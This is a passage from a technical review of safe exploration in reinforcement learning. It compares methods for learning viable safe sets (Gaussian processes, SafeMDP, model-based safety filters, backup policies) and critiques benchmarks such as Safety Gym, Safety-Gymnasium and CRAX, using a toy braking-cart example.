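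Heim and colleagues had computed the true sets by brute force, which made it easy to choose good settings for the Gaussian process. A designer with a new robot would not know these sets. Heim and colleagues recommend the method for machines whose failures are costly but not critical, such as small legged robots.

The running leg's failures clustered along one edge of the viable set, where the measure drops suddenly to zero because the model reaches states that can't physically exist, such as a leg that starts underground. The Gaussian process gives neighbouring points similar values, so it keeps predicting that the next point is safe until enough failures correct it. At the other edges the measure shrinks gradually, so the learner can predict where it will reach zero without going there.

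The cart has both kinds of edge. At speed 3, the number of viable actions falls from 2 to 1 to 0 as the distance to the wall shrinks from 10 to 3, which gives some warning. A parked cart has 3 viable actions at distances of 2 or more, and still has 2 at distance 1.

### Learning only the failures that matter

A learner may not need to find the whole boundary. Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021), in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, start from a given policy and correct it as little as possible. The learner then has to rule out only the *critical set*, which is the unviable actions at least as close to the policy's choice as the closest viable action is. For the cart, this set is empty if the given policy always brakes, and contains all 30 unviable state-action pairs in the viable states if it always accelerates.

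A test of this on the spaceship used a simple policy that calculates thrust from the ship's position with a linear formula. Over 20 episodes and 196 samples, the ship crashed four times. The corrected policy differed from the ideal one by 2% of the thrust range on average, although the learned set was 43% smaller than the true viable set. With a policy that picks thrusts at random, every viable action matters, and the learned set was only 9% smaller than the true one after 197 samples.

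Four crashes in 196 samples is a rate of about 2%, against 8% in the earlier experiment, but the two rates aren't directly comparable. The later spaceship had a maximum thrust of 0.8 instead of 0.5, which makes about twice as much of its range viable. The later learner also started from a cautious estimate instead of a deliberately bad one.

### The island in AI Safety Gridworlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) includes a small task that directly tests for failures during training. A robot on an island has to walk to a goal, one square at a time. It isn't waterproof, so stepping into the water breaks it and ends the episode. The robot loses 1 point for each step and gains 50 for reaching the goal.

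The environment also gives the learner its distance, in steps, from the nearest water. The learner is supposed to keep this distance above zero throughout training and afterwards.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard deep learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to reach the goal, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times. Neither algorithm has a way to use the safety signal provided. Solving a task is therefore no evidence that training was safe, but these results don't show that the task is hard for a method that uses the signal.

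The signal makes cautious exploration fairly easy. One move changes the distance to water by at most one, so every move from a square at distance 2 or more is safe. A robot that has just stepped to distance 1 can retrace its last step. The same rule would fail for the braking cart, which at (3, 3) is three units from the wall but already certain to crash.

### Growing a known safe set

Turchetta and colleagues designed SafeMDP for a learner that knows how it moves but not which places are dangerous, such as a rover on unmapped ground. It can measure a safety number wherever it stands, and this number must never fall below a threshold h. The method assumes that the number changes by at most L per unit of distance. A new state s then counts as safe if some state s' in the known safe set satisfies

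l(s') − L × distance(s, s') ≥ h,

where l(s') is the lowest plausible value at s', given noisy measurements and a Gaussian process.

Suppose h is 0, L is 1 per metre, and the number is, with high confidence, at least 3 where the rover stands. Everything within 3 metres is then safe. The rover can drive towards the edge of that circle, measure again, and extend the safe set. It chooses the most uncertain of the states that could enlarge the set and takes the shortest safe path there.

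A state must also be reachable in one step from the known set, and the rover must be able to return from it through safe states. Otherwise the rover might drive into a pit that has a safe floor but no way out. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the method explores everything it can safely reach and never visits an unsafe state.

The return requirement is stricter than viability. The braking cart can't reverse, so if it starts parked at distance 10, it can't return after moving, and the method would keep it there forever. The method also rules out a starting set of all ten parked states, which would solve this because the cart could always brake into one of them. It requires a path between every two starting states, and the cart can't get from distance 5 back to distance 10.

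Wachi and Sui add a reward. Their learner first expands the safe set, then maximizes reward inside it. It stops exploring once the best policy would stay inside the set even if rewards outside were as high as plausible and rewards inside were as low as plausible.

They tested this on a grid of real Martian terrain, where slopes steeper than 25° counted as unsafe. With early stopping, the learner earned 78% of the reward of one given the terrain and rewards in advance, compared with 49% without early stopping. SafeMDP, which ignores reward, earned 34%. None of the methods took an unsafe action.

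These guarantees fail if the smoothness assumption is wrong. If the rover's safety number can actually change by 2 per metre, the ground may become unsafe after 1.5 metres, but the method still treats everything within 3 metres as safe. At a crevasse, no finite L is correct. The learner gets no warning, because every measurement taken on smooth ground is consistent with its assumption. A very large L protects against this but limits exploration. With L at 10 per metre, the rover could move only 30 centimetres from a point with a reading of 3, and on a grid with one-metre squares it would never move at all.

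The approach also needs a measure of safety that worsens before failure, such as the slope of the ground. Heim and colleagues object that designers usually have to invent this measure, and that it only indicates what might cause a failure.

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) applies a similar limit to the policy instead of the terrain. Each update is small enough to use at most half of a conservative estimate of the safety margin. Under the proof's smoothness assumptions, every policy tried during T updates stays within its constraints with probability at least 1 − Tδ, where δ is the error probability per update. With 1,000 updates and δ at 0.00001, that probability is at least 99%.

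### Learning how the system moves

A learner that knows which states count as failures only has to learn how the system moves, and it can often do that far from those states. If the cart learns on open track that coasting at speed 3 covers three units, and someone tells it where the wall is, it can work out that coasting at (3, 3) ends in a crash.

Eisele and colleagues build on this idea with Dyna-SAuR. "Dyna" refers to methods that learn a model of the system and then train a policy on the model's predictions. Their model consists of seven neural networks that each predict the next state. These predictions tend to diverge where training data is sparse, so the divergence marks the regions where the model is unreliable.

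The method trains a safety filter entirely inside the model. The filter earns 1 point for every step on which the system has not failed and the model's uncertainty is low. If the system fails or leaves the region of low uncertainty, the filter loses 100 points and the run ends. The policy then trains behind this filter, partly in the model and partly in the real environment. The new data make the model reliable over a larger region, so the next filter can allow more actions.

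The experiments used two simulated machines. The first is a cart that must reach a point near the end of its track without hitting the end or letting the pole balanced on it lean more than about 24°. The second is a two-legged walker with 17 state variables and six motors, which must keep its body within a range of heights and angles. Once the walker has jumped too high, it can do nothing in the air to prevent failure.

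The comparison methods were PPO with a self-adjusting crash penalty, a method that learns a filter by interacting with the environment, and a model-based learner with no safety mechanism. On both machines, Dyna-SAuR had at most 1% as many failures during training as any of them. On the cart and pole, it failed at most once in each of ten runs and earned more reward than the other two safe methods. On the walker, it earned about as much as penalized PPO. The learner with no safety mechanism earned the most reward on both machines.

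These counts leave out the data that Dyna-SAuR needs before it starts. Eisele and colleagues collected 30,000 steps for the cart and pole and 4 million for the walker, without any safety constraints. A stabilizing controller chose every other action, and the rest were random. Episodes last at most 500 steps, so the walker's data come from at least 8,000 episodes, any of which could have ended in a fall. The comparison was fair, since the learners without access to these data got the same number of uncounted practice steps. But a reduction by a factor of 100 after 4 million uncounted steps is a weaker result than the same reduction without prior data.

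The certain region seems trustworthy, at least on the cart and pole. In one training run, Eisele and colleagues compared five successive models with the true motion over a grid of states, and every prediction inside the certain region had an error below 0.01. On the walker, the region grew less and the reward stopped improving. They list exploration in systems with many variables as a limitation.

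### Where the missing knowledge can come from

The problem of the two tracks applies to all of these methods. Each avoids failures to the extent that someone gives the learner knowledge it would otherwise have to gain by failing.

A prior model is the easiest source of information about where failure lies, if it is accurate near the boundary. A simulation with the wrong spring still helped the running leg's learner, because the learner used it only for the general shape of the safety measure. A learner that used the same simulation to locate the boundary would have put the boundary in the wrong place.

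Logged data suit a plant or vehicle that people already operate, since any failures in the logs have already happened. But careful operators rarely go near the boundary, so their logs contain little about it. Eisele and colleagues therefore added random actions to cover more of what the motors can do. When someone has to collect the data specially, as Dalal and colleagues did for their filter, the failures happen during collection instead and go uncounted.

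A trusted backup policy lets the learner experiment wherever the backup could still recover from the worst result. If the designer knows that full braking works and that one step can't raise the cart's speed by more than 1, the cart can safely try any action in 20 of its 40 viable states. At speed 1, for example, it can experiment at distance 4 or more. But it would never discover that coasting from (7, 3) is viable, so it would brake there and earn a return of 2.9 instead of 5.61.

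*A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments* (Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta, 2024) combines a backup policy with practice in a simulator. The learner first spends 4,000 episodes in a small grid with a moving obstacle, where collisions do no harm. It uses this experience to train a classifier that recognizes states from which a collision may follow within two steps. In larger grids, a hand-written policy takes over whenever the classifier detects danger, and either waits or moves out of the obstacle's path. The table shows the share of the 2,000 training episodes that ended in a collision.

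| Grid | Q-learning alone | Q-learning with backup | Sarsa alone | Sarsa with backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.7% | 6.2% | 17.0% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 14.8% | 3.2% | 10.1% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 12.9% | 4.8% | 9.2% | 2.7% |

Even the best of these rates means about 18 collisions. Part of the improvement may also come from a larger action set, because the backup policy can stand still, while the ordinary learners have to turn or move forward at every step. Entezami and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier makes mistakes and that a reliable backup may be hard to define for other tasks.

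The remaining option is to accept failures but limit when they happen. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability, its method commits violations only during a first phase of bounded length and runs only safe policies afterward. The bound grows with the square of the number of states, so it is most useful for small systems.

In a simulator, a learner can fail as often as training requires. If training ends before the policy controls a real machine, only the finished policy's failures matter, and a method that crashes thousands of times in training may be the best choice. If the policy keeps learning on the machine, untried actions become dangerous wherever the machine differs from the simulator.

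## Whether results from small environments hold in larger ones

A method that keeps the braking cart from crashing may not keep a walking robot from falling. The cart has two state variables, one actuator and three commands. The robot may have dozens of state variables and a motor at every joint, and its sensors may not detect what it is about to hit.

Small environments are useful because they give exact answers and let researchers isolate causes. If a policy crashes the cart from (6, 3), anyone can check that the crash was avoidable and that coasting was the mistake. When a humanoid robot falls, usually nobody can say whether it could have recovered. A researcher can also give the cart a stronger brake, hold everything else fixed, and attribute the seven extra viable states to that brake.

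The case for large environments is that small ones leave out much of what makes real machines hard to control. With many state variables, a learner has to estimate values with a neural network instead of storing one for each state. Forces change abruptly when a robot's foot lands. A camera image may not show an obstacle or how fast it is approaching. Some methods also depend on the system being small. A filter can easily check all three of the cart's commands, but 17 motors with three settings each have about 129 million combinations.

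### A fair comparison on a small system

For a fair comparison, every method should have the same dynamics, action set and control interval. Otherwise, a difference between kernels can look like a difference between methods. The methods should also get the same amount of earlier data and the same tuning effort.

Test episodes should start in viable states, so that the policy could have avoided any failure, and many should start near the kernel's edge. Suppose a policy brakes in every state except (6, 3), where it coasts. It crashes from only two viable states, (6, 3) and (9, 4), because braking from (9, 4) leads to (6, 3). If every test starts with the cart parked at distance 10, the policy never crashes. If tests start in a random viable state, it crashes 5% of the time. If they start only in the ten states where braking is the only viable action, it crashes 20% of the time, so finding the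 fault takes far fewer tests.

Experiments should report task return, failures during training and failures after training separately, because a policy that always brakes has a perfect safety record but does nothing useful. A learner that crashes 1,000 times during training and never again is suitable for a simulator. If a learner never crashes in training but fails in 1% of later episodes, it may not be suitable for a simulator or a real machine.

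Ray and colleagues recommend a similar division for their benchmark, reporting the final policy's return and safety cost, and the average cost per step over all of training. They acknowledge that a steady run and one that swings between safe and dangerous behaviour can have the same average.

Tests without a failure also only put an upper limit on a policy's failure rate. If a policy fails with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing no failures in 100 independent runs is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when p is about 3%, so 100 runs without a failure still allow a true failure rate of up to about 3% at 95% confidence. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, so showing that a policy fails less than once in 1,000 runs takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. At the same confidence level, the robot-arm policies that succeeded in all 12 of Azimi and colleagues' trials could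 still fail up to about 22% of the time.

The cart avoids this problem. Its motion is deterministic, so if the policy is also deterministic, one run from each of the 40 viable states gives a complete answer.

### The two errors of a learned safe set

A learned safe set can include unviable states or leave out viable ones. Including an unviable state can cause a crash, because a filter that uses the set will let the system enter that state, while leaving out a viable state only restricts the policy.

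Researchers use conflicting names for the error of labelling an unsafe state safe. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* calls it a false positive, while *ConDR* (2026) calls it a false negative. A reader comparing error rates has to check how each paper defines these terms.

The cart example shows why a single accuracy figure isn't enough. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted safety equation classifies all 40 viable states correctly but also classifies two unviable states, (5, 4) and (6, 4), as safe. Its overall accuracy is 96%, but it misclassifies 20% of the unviable states. A filter that used the resulting safe set would accept six of the 30 unviable state-action pairs. A set that contains only the ten parked states includes no unviable states, but it leaves out 75% of the viable ones.

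*Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) reports precision, the share of states labeled safe that are actually safe. On the cart, precision is 95% for the set with the two errors and 100% for the cautious set of ten parked states, so the cautious set ranks higher on precision alone.

For large systems, the true safe set is usually unknown. *Forward Trajectory Steering* compares its learned values with exact ones only on problems that have a known solution. To score the learned safe set, it runs the learned controller from many states and checks whether the system avoids failure. If the problem includes a disturbance, it uses the one that the learned values identify as worst. A failed run doesn't prove that the state was unviable, because a better controller might have survived. When there is a disturbance, success isn't proof of viability either, since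 the learned disturbance may be weaker than the true worst case.

Even a correct error rate can obscure mistakes at the boundary between classes, where a filter makes its decisions. On a grid of 401 by 301 states, shifting a boundary 400 squares long by one square changes only about 0.3% of the classifications.

*Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with other neural methods on a drone that moves vertically, a quadrotor with 13 state variables and an abstract system with 40. The methods had similar overall accuracy and misclassified similar shares of unsafe states as safe. But on the vertical drone and the 40-variable system, where Lee and colleagues also measured the boundary between safe and unsafe states, their method located that boundary more accurately and made fewer mistakes about its overall shape.

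Some researchers train the network to err on the cautious side. Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, trained one network for many arrangements of obstacles. They warn that an ordinary network's errors can go in either direction, so in rare arrangements it may classify unsafe states as safe with no sign of the error. Their training starts from a cautious set and enlarges it towards the true one. On a quadrotor with ten state variables, this led to markedly fewer collisions than the methods they compared it with. *ConDR* is also designed to produce an unsafe region larger than the true one. Both methods classify more viable states as unsafe in order to classify fewer unviable states as safe.

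Learned safety values can work on systems much too large for a grid. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* reports accurate values on problems with up to 80 state variables. It also describes a filter for a small racing car, trained on inputs with more than 16,000 numbers. The filter worked on tracks that were not in its training data and on a physical car. This is evidence that the filter can prevent collisions, but nobody can check its boundary state by state.

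### Known equations with more realistic machines

Yuan and colleagues built safe-control-gym so that researchers could compare learning with conventional control on the same systems. The three systems are a pole balanced on a cart, a drone that moves only vertically, and a drone that moves in a vertical plane. The software gives controllers direct access to the equations of motion and the constraints.

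The vertical drone behaves much like the continuous cart. Its upward acceleration is

thrust / mass − gravity.

A drone whose motors can produce a thrust of twice its weight can accelerate upward at up to 9.81 metres per second squared. If it is falling at 2 metres per second, it needs about 0.2 metres to stop.

The drone in the plane is harder to control because no actuator pushes it sideways. It has two thrusts, T₁ and T₂, one on each side, and its sideways acceleration is

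sin(tilt) × (T₁ + T₂) / mass.

To stop drifting, the drone has to tilt first. A difference between its two thrusts changes how fast it turns, which changes its tilt, then its sideways speed, and finally its position.

The software can randomize the starting state, the masses and the length of the pole. It can also add noise, steps or sudden impulses to the commands and sensor readings, or apply outside forces such as wind. A researcher can therefore introduce one source of difficulty at a time.

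Yuan and colleagues compared PPO and SAC with GP-MPC, a controller that plans ahead with a model and uses a Gaussian process to correct the model from data. They deliberately gave GP-MPC a model whose parameters were overestimated by 150%. Even before training, it performed as well as the reinforcement learning methods did after about 1,000 seconds of simulated data. It reached its best performance with roughly a tenth of the data those methods used, or less. Yuan and colleagues attribute this mostly to GP-MPC starting with a reasonable model.

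That advantage matters more on a real machine than in simulation. The simulator runs 10 to 20 times faster than real time, so 1,000 simulated seconds take less than two minutes.

They compared the safety of GP-MPC, a learned control barrier function, PPO alone, and PPO with the one-step filter that Dalal and colleagues had tested on the Ball and Spaceship tasks. On the cart and pole, GP-MPC and the barrier function needed much less data than filtered PPO to reduce constraint violations. After training, these three methods had similar violation rates, while unfiltered PPO had more violations than GP-MPC or the barrier function.

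Yuan and colleagues then had the planar drone follow a path that went outside its permitted region. GP-MPC stayed within the limits and followed the path as well as it could. PPO with the filter reduced violations but had trouble balancing the limits against following the path. This differs from the perfect record in the Ball and Spaceship tasks, where quick corrections were possible. The drone's commands take longer to change its position, which may explain the difference, but Yuan and colleagues did not test this.

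Robustness to one kind of disturbance didn't guarantee robustness to another. A policy trained against an adversary that disturbed its commands coped well with noisy commands but less well with a pole of the wrong length. Training with poles of different lengths made PPO more robust. GP-MPC tolerated errors in the pole's length better than ordinary PPO, but it chose commands less often, which may have let the effects of noise build up. Yuan and colleagues caution that such comparisons depend on careful tuning.

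### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

Safety Gym, which Ray and colleagues released in 2019, moved the comparison to robots that have to find their way around obstacles. It has three robots:

- Point has one actuator for turning and one for moving forwards or backwards.
- Car has two independently driven wheels, which it must coordinate to move or turn.
- Doggo has four legs with three controls each, or 12 in all.

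Each robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding things such as dangerous areas, fragile vases and moving objects. The layout changes every episode, so a policy can't succeed by memorizing one route. The robots sense their surroundings through simulated lidar instead of receiving a full description of them.

Ray and colleagues tested two Lagrangian methods, which adjust the penalty for unsafe steps during training, and CPO, which recalculates a penalty at every update. One Lagrangian method used PPO and the other used TRPO, a related algorithm. They ran three random seeds per environment with a limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode. The table gives return and excess cost (unsafe steps above the limit) relative to PPO without a safety mechanism, which scores 1 on both.

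| Method | Return, Point | Excess cost, Point | Return, Doggo | Excess cost, Doggo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| CPO | 1.01 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 1.07 |

The Lagrangian methods more or less kept to the limit, while CPO did not. This contradicted earlier results for CPO, and Ray and colleagues infer that the new environments were harder than the earlier ones. The Lagrangian methods could move Point fairly safely but could hardly get Doggo to do anything useful within the limit, even though ordinary PPO could make Doggo walk. Doggo differs from Point in its number of actuators, its need to walk and its contact with the ground, so the experiment can't identify which of these differences caused the problem.

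*Safety-Gymnasium*, the successor to Safety Gym, added new robots, camera images and tasks in which several policies each control part of one body. It tested 16 algorithms in 54 environments. On tasks that limited a robot's speed, PPO-Lagrangian's safety cost was 98% lower than ordinary PPO's, and its reward was 45% lower.

The braking cart's swings under a self-adjusting penalty also appeared in *Safety-Gymnasium*, where PPO-Lagrangian swung between strongly unsafe and strongly safe behaviour more than CPO did. Adding the control terms that Stooke and colleagues proposed made strongly unsafe episodes less common.

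The ranking of methods was less dependable, because different code for the same algorithm gave different results. In a task where a car has to press buttons, *Safety-Gymnasium*'s version of the FOCOPS algorithm had a cost 1.21 times the limit. The original version had a cost 6.02 times the limit and earned far more reward. Measured differences between two algorithms may therefore be partly due to how each was coded. *Safety-Gymnasium* also warns that its results may not transfer well to complex real-world uses.

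### CRAX

Large benchmarks have been slow to run, which limits how often researchers can repeat an experiment. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) moved both the simulation and the training onto a graphics processor in *CRAX*. On three tasks also found in *Safety-Gymnasium*, *CRAX* ran 25 to 180 times as many steps per second at peak speed. Their full evaluation took two weeks on one processor, and they estimate that the older software would have taken almost a year.

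*CRAX* has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. In three of them, a simple robot with two actuators has to reach goals, push a block or move in a circle while avoiding hazards. A two-jointed arm has to reach a target without touching forbidden areas. The other four require walking:

- A humanoid with 17 actuators has to keep below a speed limit.
- The same humanoid has to stay under a low ceiling.
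- A two-legged walker with six actuators has to avoid stepping on hazards.
- A six-legged robot with 12 actuators has to keep certain feet off the ground.

Tomilin and colleagues trained seven safe reinforcement learning methods and ordinary PPO for 500 million steps in each of the 24 settings, with ten random seeds. They counted a method as safe in a setting if its average cost per episode was below 25, and ranked the safe method with the highest reward first.

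| Method | How it handles cost | Wins | Safe settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 2 | 12% |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 1 | 50% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Adjusts its price during training | 2 | 96% |
| PPO-PID | Adjusts its price with extra control terms | 1 | 79% |
| PPO-Sauté | Adds the remaining budget to the state | 1 | 25% |
| P3O | Raises a penalty while the cost is too high | 8 | 71% |
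| FOCOPS | Limits each policy update and its expected cost | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | Switches between raising reward and lowering cost | 3 | 58% |

No method was best on both measures. PPO-Lagrangian was safe in 23 of the 24 settings but won only two, because it often gave up a lot of reward. On the hardest goal-reaching task, it got a reward of 7.0 with a cost of 18.8, while P3O got a reward of 56.0 with a cost of 23.5.

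The percentages depend heavily on the highest cost that counts as safe. Most of these methods are designed to use the cost allowance, so their costs often end up close to 25. PPO-Lagrangian's only unsafe result was 25.3, and P3O's seven ranged from 25.2 to 29.0. If a cost of up to 27 counted as safe, P3O's share of safe results would rise from 71% to 88%, and CRPO's from 58% to 88%. PPO-Sauté's cost of about 480 on the easiest version of the humanoid speed task counts as one unsafe result, the same as PPO-Lagrangian's 25.3.

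A win can also be weak evidence that an algorithm is good at earning reward safely. P3O won the hardest foot-lifting task with a reward of 0.1, while ordinary PPO earned 15.6 by ignoring the cost. PPO won two settings despite having no safety mechanism, because the behaviour that earned the most reward happened to stay within the limit.

#### How many runs a ranking needs

Random seeds determine a network's starting values and the random events in its training, so the same method can give quite different results with different seeds. To measure this variation, Tomilin and colleagues ran 20 seeds on each of the eight easiest tasks. The half-width of the 95% confidence interval fell from about 90% of the average score with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. It fell more slowly after that, and on some tasks it was still about 30% with 20 seeds.

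A narrow interval can also be misleading. On the arm-reaching and block-pushing tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to agree.

Changing one ordinary training setting reversed the ranking of two methods. PPO has a clipping parameter that limits how much one update can change the policy. In a separate test on the easiest block-pushing task, with three seeds and 300 million steps, Tomilin and colleagues lowered this parameter from 0.3 to 0.1. PPO-Lagrangian's reward rose from 25.3 to 81.2, with a cost just under the limit. This put it ahead of FOCOPS, which doesn't use the parameter and had a reward of 50.3. In another test, changing one of FOCOPS's own settings raised its reward from 52.8 to 71.2. The original ranking on this task therefore reflects how well each method's settings happened to suit the task.

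Such choices affected the cost much less than the reward. On the goal-reaching and block-pushing tasks, PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and FOCOPS stayed within about 1.5 units of the cost limit in all but one configuration. The evidence that these algorithms stay close to a cost limit is therefore stronger than the evidence about which of them earns the most reward within it.

Final scores also did not show what happened during training. Tomilin and colleagues compared four methods on the easiest tasks. P3O learned fastest on average, but it also exceeded the cost limit the most on every task where any method exceeded it, except moving in a circle. On the humanoid speed task, its final policy was safe, but its average overshoot during training was larger than the limit itself. A designer who can train only on the real robot might therefore reject P3O, even though it had the most wins.

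#### Learning from images

In most tests, the policies received measurements such as joint positions, speeds and lidar readings. Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPO and three safe methods on 64×64-pixel images. No method, including PPO, learned a useful policy on five of the eight tasks. On the other three, every method earned less reward with images from a camera on the robot than with measurements, and even less with images from an outside camera. The cost limit also became harder to satisfy.

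Each policy received one still image at a time, which doesn't show speed. The braking cart's policy also lacks speed information when it receives only the cart's distance from the wall. This missing information may explain part of the poor performance, but the experiment doesn't separate its effect from the difficulty of interpreting images.

#### What a cost below 25 allows

*CRAX* counts a policy as safe if its average cost is below 25, even if the policy sometimes enters a failure set. A robot can drive into a hazard, incur a cost and drive out again. It also incurs a cost and carries on when a restricted foot touches the ground, whereas the braking cart can't continue after hitting the wall.

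Some events that look more like failures may not add to the cost. In the humanoid speed task, a fall ends the episode, but the cost depends only on how fast the humanoid moves. A humanoid that fell immediately would therefore have almost no cost and would count as safe. The problem would show up in its low reward, which is another reason to read reward and cost together.

These scores measure how well methods trade reward against an average cost, not how often a robot entered a state from which it could no longer avoid failure. Nobody has computed the viability kernels of these robots, so the benchmark can't separate unavoidable costs from avoidable ones.

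### Raising the difficulty while keeping the answers

In *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning*, Pleiss, Schmidt and Schiffer (2026) tried to combine the exact answers of small environments with the difficulty of large ones. They generate artificial tasks with any number of state variables and actuators, and with a known best action in every state.

Each state variable and command is a number between 0 and 1. If s is the current state and a the action, the next state is

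ψ(s + aW + b),

where W and b are random numbers that stay fixed for a given task. W spreads the effect of each command over the state variables, and ψ folds the result back into the range from 0 to 1. With one state variable and one actuator, W is 1. If s is 0.3, a is 0.4 and b is 0.1, the sum is 0.8, and ψ turns it into 0.4.

Pleiss and colleagues prove that this folding keeps evenly spread states evenly spread. The system therefore doesn't drift into a small part of its state space, which could make the task easier.

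They also create the best policy in advance, using a random neural network that turns each state into a target action. Adding layers makes the target more complicated without changing the number of variables. The reward depends on how close the learner's action is to the target:

reward = max(0, 1 − 4 × average error).

An average error of 0.1 gives a reward of 0.6, and an average error of 0.25 or more gives a reward of 0. The cut-off is 0.25 because a policy that always picks 0.5 has about that average error without learning anything. The best possible reward is always 1, so a researcher can calculate exactly how far each action's reward fell short of 1.

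Pleiss and colleagues trained PPO, SAC and TD3 with ten seeds per configuration. They started from a standard task with eight state variables and four actuators and changed one property at a time. TD3 did exceptionally well on simple tasks, but its performance fell fastest as the number of variables grew. SAC performed best with large state and action spaces, and PPO performed best when rewards arrived only at long intervals. The best algorithm on a small task may therefore not be the best on a larger one, even if only the size changes. Pleiss and colleagues present these results as a check that the environments work, not as new discoveries.

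The policies were also tested on states outside the range used in training. Performance fell by an average of 1.38% just outside that range and by 5.10% in the furthest region, where the range was up to twice as wide. These drops are larger than they look, because a policy that always picks 0.5 scores about 75%. A fall of five points is therefore about a fifth of the gap between that policy and a perfect one.

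The tasks leave out abrupt changes such as contact, and Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks don't simulate discontinuous motion or severe bottlenecks. Unlike the braking cart, the tasks also have no unviable states, from which failure is unavoidable. An episode can end early if an action is too far from the target, but the target action is available in every state and always earns the full reward, whatever mistakes came before. To test whether a policy avoids unviable states, a builder would have to add a failure set and dynamics that can make failure unavoidable, while keeping the kernel known. Pleiss and colleagues leave safe reinforcement learning to future work.
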